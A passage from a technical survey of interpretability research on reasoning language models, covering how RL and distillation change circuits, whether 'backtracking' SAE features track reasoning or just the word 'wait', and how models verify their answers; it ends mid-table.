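In science questions, too, RL seems to leave more of the original mechanism in place. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after each kind of training. To find a circuit, they paired each question with an altered version, for example one about a different molecule. For every attention head $h$, they then learned a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the head's outputs on the two versions:

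$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

Training rewarded a mixture for giving the answer to the altered question and penalised it for using too many heads. The heads with $m_h$ near 1 form the circuit.

The original model's circuit had 297 heads, the SFT model's had about 265 and the RL model's had about 296. The SFT model kept 52% of the original circuit's heads and the RL model kept 68%. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the gap widened with training, reaching 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL after two passes through the data.

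Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 attention heads. A random set the size of the SFT circuit (265 heads) would include about 46% of the original circuit, and one the size of the RL circuit (296 heads) would include about 51%. SFT's 52% is therefore only about 6 points above chance, while RL's 68% is about 17 points above it. About a third of the difference between the methods comes from the RL circuit's larger size. A circuit this large and this easily replaced also may not be a very specific mechanism.

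"Preservation" is a doubtful description because Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from the SFT model. RL must therefore have restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, unless the method for finding circuits is noisy. The researchers suggest that RL may repair the original structure. Ruling out noise would require searching for the same model's circuit several times and checking how much the results overlap.

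They also found that the RL model's circuit had changed less than the SFT model's, but its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. So a model can stay close to its starting point by one measure and move away by another. Huan and colleagues found the opposite for outputs, which stayed much closer to the base model's after RL than after SFT. The circuit study covers only attention heads, but most of the computation that distillation adds to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B seems to be in the MLP layers.

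### What reinforcement learning changes in a tic-tac-toe player

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can label every position exactly and check which facts about it a model represents. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small instruction-trained models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) to write out their reasoning and choose the best move. After training, the models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting. Before training, they found it in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format.

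Nagar and Tan fitted probes to activations from a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model before and after RL. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.000 both times. Scores barely changed for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent (0.861 to 0.856), and for which positions are rotations or reflections of each other (0.686 to 0.684). RL greatly improved the model's play but made none of these facts easier to read from the activations.

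RL changed which facts about the game were most prominent in the model's activations. Nagar and Tan passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder and reduced them to two dimensions. In the original model, the main axis at layer 12 separated positions by whose turn it was. After training, it separated them mainly by the stage of the game. Both facts are plain from the prompt, so they conclude that RL taught the model to make better use of information already in the prompt, rather than to represent strategy.

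The model's play partly supports this. It chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected boards only about 57% of the time. When the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. A model with a general grasp of the game should have done better on both tests.

They also looked for where the model decides on its move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and, at the position where the model gives its answer, replaced the activation for one board with the activation for the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The model therefore does not decide on its move in the middle layers, where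 the researchers saw the clear change.

This doesn't rule out that RL built something new. A good move depends on calculation as well as on facts about the board, and a probe for those facts wouldn't detect a better way of combining them in the late layers. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they would miss anything it works out while reasoning. Nagar and Tan also tried SFT for comparison, but the SFT models only repeated the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether distillation would have added the strategic concepts that RL did not.

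## Whether backtracking features cause backtracking or only mark the word "wait"

Much of the evidence for all three views depends on features that researchers call "backtracking features". The name can mean that a feature is active when the model backtracks, that it makes the model more likely to write "Wait", or that it changes the course of the reasoning. Writing "Wait" doesn't always change the course, as in "Wait, is 7 × 8 really 56? Yes". A model can also change course without the word, as in "That gives a negative length, so I'll use coordinates".

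The word "wait" itself has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer as the model writes and finds a point where that probability jumps. Before the jump, "wait" typically reopens or extends a line of thought, while after it the model has generally reached its solution and is double-checking or summarising.

### Steering vectors from labelled text

In their earlier steering study, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o split chains of thought into passages and label each one: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking, defined as deciding to change approach. They didn't steer restating or deduction, because these take up similar shares of ordinary and reasoning models' answers.

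The paper scaled each vector to the size of the model's average activation. It used attribution patching to choose the layer for steering backtracking, which was layer 12 of 32 in the distilled Llama-8B, layer 17 of 28 in the distilled Qwen-1.5B and layer 29 of 48 in the distilled Qwen-14B. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector raised the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered that share. The paper gives the size of these changes only in a chart.

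A vector that only promoted "Wait" could have passed both steps. The patching score measures how much the next-token prediction changes just before a labelled passage, which is often where the model is about to write "Wait". The researchers avoided early layers whose vectors closely resembled individual tokens, but a vector from a middle layer can still promote a word. GPT-4o could also see the word when it labelled the steered text. In the paper's annotated example, a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, the only passage labelled as backtracking begins "Wait, perhaps". The model changes its idea there, from a real city to a picture of one, but we can't tell whether GPT-4o was responding to the change of idea or to the word.

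Venhoff and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones or measure whether steering changed answer accuracy. Their results are good evidence that the vectors control how often the model writes passages that look like backtracking, but weaker evidence that the vectors control which approach the model takes.

### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues started from the word itself in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, then asked which features affect the chance of "wait". Write $M$ for the total probability of tokens such as "Wait" and "wait" just before the model first writes one. A feature's contribution is the amount by which $M$ falls when the feature is switched off. They estimated the contributions of all the features at once from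 a gradient:

$$m_j \approx f_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}M\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction in the distilled model, not the base model. If feature $j$ has a score $f_j$ of 2, and a small step along $\mathbf{d}_j$ raises $M$ at a rate of 0.03 per unit, the feature contributes about $2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$, or six percentage points. The researchers averaged these estimates over 620 texts and studied the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

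The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". When the researchers added them to the model's activations, the text often degenerated into "WaitWait", and subtracting them made "wait" disappear. The researchers' best guess is that these features simply help produce the word, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger any pattern of reasoning.

The researchers asked the model for three prime numbers that add up to 100 and suppressed features starting just before its first "wait". Depending on the feature, the model returned to its initial approach, expressed uncertainty, or wrapped up its answer. A feature's effect on the next word is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the reasoning. However, these examples all come from one prompt, and at the highest strength the added vector was 1.5 times as large as the activation it changed. Adding features that promote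 "wait" even delayed the first "wait" slightly, which the researchers attribute to steering too hard.

They also steered four features on 100 problems from MATH500, for the first 100 tokens of each answer. Without steering, the model solved 81 problems. With the three suppressing features it solved 79, 81 and 84, all within chance of 81, but with the promoting feature it solved only 61. All four features made the answers 21% to 45% longer without a clear gain in accuracy. There was no comparison with random features, so we don't know whether any vector of that size would have lengthened the answers.

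### How ReasonScore chooses features by their words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a word list to search an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 19 of the same distilled Llama model. To build the list, they looked for words that R1 uses much more often than written solutions to the same problems do. They removed words that are common in books and chose ten that seemed to signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. ReasonScore then measures how far a feature's activity concentrates around those words:

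$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the activity is spread over the ten words. It is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 for a feature that responds to only one word, so such a feature can't get a positive score. If a feature responds equally to two words, $H_i$ is 0.30, which shrinks the first term to 43% of its size.

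Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 after inspecting them by hand. They tested these on MATH500 and chose ten for further steering: the nine that raised accuracy most and one that shortened the answers. The table shows results for four of the ten, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four answers.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens |
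|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 | 50.0% | 7,900 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 53.0% | 7,500 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 52.0% | 8,500 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 51.0% | 9,000 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 | 46.5% | 6,700 |

The largest gain was on the AIME, from 16 problems solved to 20. With ten features tested, the best one could improve that much by chance. The MATH500 gains are probably inflated too, because the researchers used that benchmark to select the features. Several other features improved all three scores slightly, but every comparison uses the same unsteered results, so if those were low by chance, all of these features would look helpful. The feature with the largest AIME gain also made the reasoning slightly shorter, which doesn't fit the idea that these features help by making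 the model think longer.

The method is also partly circular. It selects features that are active around words such as "maybe" and "but", and one criterion in the manual inspection was whether a feature affects the logits of words related to reasoning. If amplifying such a feature produces more hesitant text, that mostly reflects how the feature was selected. Measuring accuracy avoids this problem because the word list contains no information about which answers are right, but the accuracy results are too noisy to settle the question.

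Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model. They trained an SAE on base Llama and then continued its training on the distilled model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 appeared in the original SAE, and only 4% appeared when training continued on the base model with reasoning text. With both the distilled model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. If these features only detected words, we might expect to find more of them in the base model when it processes the same text. But the threshold is strict. The backtracking direction that Ward, Lin and colleagues derived from base Llama had a similarity of 0.74 to the one from the distilled model, so it would only just count as present.

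### What happens when the words appear in ordinary text

A more direct test is to insert the words that activate a feature into text that contains no reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* with several SAEs, including the one from Galichin and colleagues. They picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text, rather than using ReasonScore. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text.

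For the distilled Llama model, this noticeably activated 77 of the 100 features from one set of reasoning texts and 59 of the 100 from another. Across all the models and datasets, the share ranged from 45% to 90%. The researchers then tested 248 of the features that had not responded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then tried to write text that activated it without containing any reasoning. It also tried to paraphrase reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 passed these tests. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

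Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty in SAEs encourages this. Suppose an activation contains a "wait" direction of size 1 and the content of the reasoning, spread over 100 perpendicular directions of size 0.1 each. The two parts have equal total energy, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. For each direction, the SAE chooses a score $z$ to minimise

$$(h - z)^2 + 0.4\,|z|$$

where $h$ is the size of the activation along it. The best choice is $h - 0.2$, or zero if $h$ is below 0.2. The SAE therefore keeps the word with a score of 0.8 and discards all of the content.

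Ma and colleagues' standard for a genuine reasoning feature may be too strict. In a model's own writing, "Wait" makes a change of plan more likely, so a feature that tracks backtracking could be expected to respond to the word. A single feature might also carry only part of the information while others carry the rest, as they acknowledge. Every feature they examined this way failed, so it is hard to know how useful a feature would have to be to pass. The test still shows that being much more active on reasoning text is not enough to identify a reasoning feature, because the feature may only be detecting how such text is worded.

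### Features of whole steps

Other researchers avoid word lists by giving the SAE one activation for each step of the reasoning. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the method is called RISE. The researchers split the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at paragraph breaks, recorded the activation at each break, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither. They averaged the features that were most active on reflection into one unit vector $\mathbf{w}$, and strengthened or weakened the part of the activation that lies along it:

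$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes that part completely. On the 2025 AIME, the model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 at $\alpha = -1.5$ and 166.9 at $\alpha = 1.5$. The same vectors also worked on graduate-level science questions, where amplifying the backtracking vector raised the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3 and removing it lowered the number to 6.5.

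Specific words can still affect the results in two ways. First, they are in the text GPT-5 uses to label the steps that determine the vectors. Second, Zhang and colleagues mostly intervened at the final layer, on the last token of a step. No later layer processes that activation, so the intervention can directly change only the word that opens the next step. Any later change happens because "Wait" is now part of the text the model continues. Promoting the word and changing the reasoning are therefore not always rival explanations, since the first can cause the second.

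They also searched for features that make the model's predictions more certain, without using labels for reflection or backtracking. Steering with these features cut backtracking steps on the AIME from 35.5 to 5.9, and the model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven. A test this small could miss a moderate loss in accuracy, but the model evidently didn't need most of its backtracking for the problems it could solve.

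*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains an SAE whose decoder reconstructs each reasoning step from the earlier steps and a sparse code for the current one. Because the decoder already has the context, the code needs to record only what the step adds. The paper reports that probes on these codes can predict a step's length, its first word and whether it is correct. These results show that the codes contain this information, but not that the model uses it to decide when to backtrack.

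### Directions that come from confidence instead of backtracking

The strongest answer to the circularity objection is a direction that controls backtracking but was found without backtracking text. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, derived one for Qwen3-8B from a guessing game. In 300 generated conversations, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only +1 or −1. Once the assistant works out the rule, it writes a paragraph such as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it to capture the difference between having succeeded and not yet having succeeded.

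On AIME problems, the model's activations moved sharply towards the low end of this axis just before it backtracked. Steering towards the low end made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards the high end made it backtrack less often. Steering also affected whether the model said its answer was probably right. This effect reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, so steering doesn't just make "yes" more likely. The researchers still detected backtracking by looking for phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", but the axis can't have come from those phrases.

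Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues compared a direction for confidence with one for backtracking in three models with 32 billion weights each. They paused each model whenever it proposed an answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The confidence direction is the average activation at high ratings minus the average at low ones. The backtracking direction is the average activation at the final proposal minus the average at earlier ones, which the model usually went on to question.

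The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. When converted directly into words, the low-confidence end gave words such as "questionable" in one of the models, while the backtracking end gave "But" and "However". Yet both directions changed the probability of a backtracking word by about the same amount, though only the confidence direction had a large effect on the model's stated confidence.

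Steering along the confidence direction also changed much more than the next word. When Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues kept steering after an earlier proposal, steering toward higher confidence led to about four fewer proposals and 1,323 fewer tokens on average, while steering toward lower confidence led to about five more proposals and 2,511 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed. When they applied weak steering from the start of the answer, one model's AIME score fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it became too confident about early steps it should have questioned.

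Another of their experiments compared how interventions affect the probability of a backtracking word with how they affect whether the model stops reasoning. They either steered the activations at a single token or left them unchanged and inserted a sentence expressing confidence in the model's answer. Steering reduced the probability of a backtracking word by 48% to 71%, compared with 3% to 31% for the sentence. But in all three models, the sentence more often led the model to finish reasoning within 128 tokens. An intervention's effect on the next word is therefore not a reliable measure of its effect on what the model does next.

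In Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3-32B, both trained with RL, activations at the final proposal tended to lie further along the confidence direction than activations at earlier proposals (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the correlation was zero, although the position of its activations along that direction still predicted the probability of a backtracking word. This could mean that the distilled model learned when to write "Wait" without linking its confidence to the decision to stop as closely as the other two did. This interpretation is tentative because the three models come from different developers and there is no comparison before and after RL.

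### When suppressing a feature produces more "waits"

Counting words can be misleading when an intervention damages the model. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in its normal thinking mode and in a direct mode, where an empty thinking section makes it answer directly. The most active feature in thinking mode responded to intermediate calculations and phrases such as "Let's see", while the most active feature in direct mode responded to mathematical formatting.

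They then suppressed the three most active features of the thinking mode, one at a time. The table shows the changes for two of them. "Hesitation words" are 16 expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me". Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Suppressed feature | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens | Length | Word variety | Answers still in the required box |
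|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | −63% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | −37% | 10% |

Cheng, Lu and colleagues interpret the first row as the model compensating for the loss of an important feature to keep its reasoning going. A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in a loop. It wrote more than five times as much text, with far less variety, and stopped giving final answers. If the loop contained "wait", the count of that word would rise without any additional reflection.

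The most active features account for much of the activation, so removing one is likely to do damage whatever it represents. Without accuracy scores or a comparison with other features of similar size, the experiment can't show that these features have a special role in reasoning. It also can't show which features the two modes share, because each mode had its own SAE.

### Controls that separate the claims

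| Control | What it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random or unrelated vectors | Whether any disturbance of the same size has the effect | Ward, Lin and colleagues |
| The same tokens in ordinary text | Whether the feature responds to words without reasoning | Ma and colleagues |
| A written sentence instead of steering | Whether changing the words alone has the effect | Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues |
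| Accuracy | Whether the changed reasoning solves more or fewer problems | Troitskii and colleagues; Galichin and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues |

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compares steering along a direction that a probe found to encode problem difficulty with steering along a random direction. The results were indistinguishable, and the length of the reasoning stayed within 5% in both cases. The probe showed that the activations contained information about difficulty, but steering gave no sign that the model used that direction. Ward, Lin and colleagues' backtracking vector, by contrast, had a stronger effect than random noise.

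Measuring how reflection affects accuracy requires changing the amount of reflection on the same questions. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers with more reflection are less often correct, but *ReflCtrl* (2025) attributes this at least partly to difficulty, because the model reflects more on hard questions. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how steering affects accuracy and finds that suppressing useful reflection is easier than inducing it. Vectors meant to increase reflection improved accuracy, but less than instructing the model to reflect.

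Researchers can also define backtracking without relying on words such as "wait". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an "aha" moment only if the model changes strategy and does better as a result. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations without writing text. It counts a model as backtracking if the model favours one answer for at least three steps in a row, later favours another for at least three, and ends with the second. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the rest.

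By that standard, much of what steering changes in ordinary reasoning models would not count as backtracking. In Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues' data, 84% to 89% of responses proposed only one distinct answer, although the models stated it five to nine times on average. Most of the "waits" after those proposals introduced another check of the same answer. But a count of changed answers would miss cases where a model drops a failing method before proposing an answer. The backtracking vectors of Venhoff and colleagues and of Ward, Lin and colleagues were meant to capture that kind of change too.

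## How reasoning models check their own answers

Models rarely check their own answers before reasoning training, but they do so occasionally. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), pretrained models re-examine their reasoning in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. Training may have built a new verification mechanism or made models use an existing one more often. To tell which, researchers need to know exactly when a check happens and what the model compares.

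### A model that labels every attempt

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with R1-Zero's recipe. The only task was CountDown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

RL made the model's output almost uniform. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another, labeling 40 + 14 + 20 = 74 as "(not 28)" and 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 as "(this works)". This loss of variety is usually a drawback of RL, but it made the position of each label predictable, so Lee and colleagues could compare the activations just before "this" with those just before "not" across many thousands of attempts. Because the prompt contains the target, they could also guess that attention heads would attend to it.

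The check is narrow. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tries the correct solution, 87 − 38 − 3, but miscalculates the result as 113 and rejects it. It compares the number it has written with the target but does not recheck the arithmetic.

### From the target number to the word "this"

Lee and colleagues worked backwards from the verdict and forwards from the prompt. Working backwards, they fitted a linear probe at each layer to separate correct attempts from wrong ones. It was usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. They then looked for parts of the MLP layers that write along the probe's directions. In Qwen models these layers are gated linear units (GLUs), whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$:

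$$\text{GLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j m_j \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad m_j = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The vectors $\mathbf{g}_j$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ determine how much of $\mathbf{v}_j$ the layer adds for an input $\mathbf{x}$. In each layer, the researchers selected the 50 output vectors closest to the probe's "correct" direction and the 50 closest to its "wrong" direction. One vector in the first group promotes the words "correct" and "accurately", and one in the second promotes "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

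Switching off the "correct" vectors lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.5 and 0.7 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" remained the most likely word, so the verdict did not change. Switching off the "failed" vectors as well worked better, because an inactive "failed" vector still adds a little of its opposite, which often promotes words for success. This happens because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs. For example, if $\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is −1 and $\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 1, then $m_j$ is about −0.27.

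Working forwards, Lee and colleagues picked out the heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just written a correct result. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 met this threshold, and all but one were in layer 22 or earlier. They call these "previous-token heads". The name usually refers to the first head of an induction circuit, but here it means a head that attends to an earlier occurrence of the same token. When the model has written "28", for example, these heads attend to the "28" in the prompt.

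To link the attention heads to the "correct" GLU vectors, the researchers scored each head by how strongly its output weights would activate those vectors. They then switched off the heads one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model's self-check always failed. This took only three heads, all in layer 17.

### What happens without the heads

Lee and colleagues ran the test on 300 problems that the model had solved and correctly labelled. Whenever the model was due to give a verdict, they set the output of the chosen heads to zero. With either the 33 heads or the three switched off, the model almost always labelled its correct solution as wrong and went on searching. Most of the "correct" GLU vectors also fell to near zero or below. As a control, they switched off random sets of 3 and 33 heads, but they report those results only in a chart.

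Lee and colleagues point out that the three heads are not the whole circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, some with as many as 17 heads, that also disabled the check. Head 14 of layer 17 is in all seven sets the paper lists, so it is probably important.

The test also used only correct solutions. If the heads detect a match, removing them should make the model write "not", but this doesn't show what would make it accept a wrong result. A few steering examples partly address this. When the researchers added the probe's "correct" direction to the activations, the model reached 52 with a target of 46 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" So the direction can change the verdict either way, at least in this model.

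### The same heads in the base model

After Lee and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples in the trained model's format, it could solve CountDown problems and label its attempts. They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They call it a general DeepSeek-R1 model, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, without RL.

| Model | Training | Heads switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
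| CountDown model | RL | 33 or 3 of 576 | Nearly always rejects its correct solution |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (base model) | The same 33 | Nearly always rejects it, at least at first |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (base model) | The same 3 | Rejects it less often |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 351 of 1,920 | Mostly rejects it at first, then corrects itself |

The second row is good evidence for reuse. The researchers chose the 33 heads by looking at the RL model, yet the base model's check depended on them too. The third row may show that RL strengthened the existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but it may also reflect how they chose the three heads. They picked those heads because they were enough in the RL model, so we would expect them to work less well in any other model. The same search on the base model might find an equally small set.

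The evidence from the distilled model is weak. The 351 heads are 18% of the total, and switching off that many could disturb much more than verification. The result also depended on how the researchers chose the heads. When they required heads to put 10% of their attention on the target, as they had for the small model, the check failed outright in only 0.4% of cases and partly in another 25%. With a looser requirement than the one they settled on, the model stopped following the format.

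Lee and colleagues switched the heads off only where the distilled model was due to give a verdict. In most cases the model first labelled a correct solution as wrong and then wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They take this as a hint of a larger circuit, but the heads may have been working again by the time the model wrote "Wait".

Models without long chains of thought have similar heads. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested how four small instruction-trained models judge solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Certain heads in the lower and middle layers respond to whether the digits of the two results match, which makes the models bad at spotting an error that appears twice. When both numbers were 16, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 12% of cases correctly, compared with about 60% when the numbers disagreed.

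All four models could do the addition perfectly, but the correct sum became readable only in the higher layers, after the comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of the Qwen model back to layer 1, its accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points. The model could compute the sum and compare numbers, but it made the comparison too early. Writing the calculation out again would solve this problem, because the new result would then be in the text, where the early layers can compare it. A long chain of thought could therefore improve verification without any new attention heads, though the experiment didn't test this.

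### Probes for whether an answer is right

Most prompts don't include the answer, so a model has nothing to compare its result with. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations still indicate if its answer is right. They studied five distilled models and QwQ-32B, splitting each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict these labels from the last layer's activation at the end of each part.

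The probes worked well on mathematics, with an AUC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems. They did worse on logic puzzles, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B's probe reached only 0.67. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time. The average calibration error was 0.01 to 0.05 on grade-school problems for all six models, and 0.08 to 0.14 on the AIME.

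A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems often worked on another, but a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to guessing. So the probes do not seem to detect a general sign of correctness. A tenth of the way to the next answer, a probe could already predict with about 65% accuracy whether that answer would be right. Accuracy rose to 79% by the time the model reached the answer.

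Zhang, Chen and colleagues also fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it did much worse than the probe for the distilled Llama model. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthened the signal. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from base Llama, not from the instruction-trained version. Each probe was also applied to its own model's answers, which were much longer for the distilled model, so the difference could come from the text as much as from the network.

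### Stopping when the probe is confident

A model that made full use of this information should stop soon after reaching an answer that is very likely right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting off R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning at the first answer that the probe scored above a threshold.

| Rule on MATH500 | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | None |
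| Stop at 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The difference between 88.6% and 88.2% is two problems out of 500. Stopping after a fixed number of answers used about as much compute as the probe at a threshold of 0.80, but scored 82.5% compared with the probe's 87.4%.

The skipped text was mostly unnecessary. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results for eight reasoning models trained by RL or distillation. More than 90% of the passages after a first answer left it unchanged or replaced one correct form with another, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. These passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

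Distillation also trains the model to reproduce R1's unnecessary checks, so the model might use its own signal to choose what to write next and still continue for as long as R1 would have. Unnecessary checks therefore don't prove that the model ignores the signal.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe could predict a model's errors from information in an activation that the model never uses to decide whether to check its answer. For example, one number in the activation might track how hard the problem is, which would help predict errors because the model gets hard problems wrong more often.

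Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from features of the text. On hard mathematics problems, their probe reached an AUC of 0.81 for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. A classifier that saw only 11 text features, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. Using the model's activations raised the AUC, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

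The researchers also continued each failed solution many times from different points, to find the step after which it could no longer reach the correct answer. At the end of these failed solutions, the probe in the larger model still rated 81% of them at least 50% likely to be correct. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step, so the signal would be of limited use for correcting errors.

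Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use the signal to improve answers. Their probe predicted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's errors with an AUC of 0.95. But steering against the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, both in this model and in one with 7 billion weights. When they used the probe's scores to choose among 12 answers, the smaller model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

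That conclusion is too strong. In one test, they blended activations from a correct solution into a different text, and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy could fall however the model uses the signal, because the blended activations don't fit the text around them. They also ran none of the interventions on a reasoning model, though they did fit a probe to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they describe as trained with RL. The probe scored 0.852, but when they compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, it did not give the wrong ones higher error scores. This is a weak test because only 14 problems had both kinds of answer, but the probe may be measuring how hard a problem is rather than whether the answer is wrong.

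Lee and colleagues have better evidence because changing the mechanism also changed the model's verdict. For harder problems, the closest equivalent is the confidence direction found by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues. Steering along it changed how many times a model re-proposed an answer, so models seem to use some estimate of their own confidence. However, that direction was derived from the confidence the models stated, not from whether they were right.

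### Stated confidence before and after training

If training improved verification, a model's stated confidence might also become more accurate. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank after distillation and again after RL. This could reflect more accurate confidence, but the gap also shrinks if a model becomes more accurate and remains equally confident. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus the gap. The table applies this to their AIME results for 2024 and 2025.

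| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Implied confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
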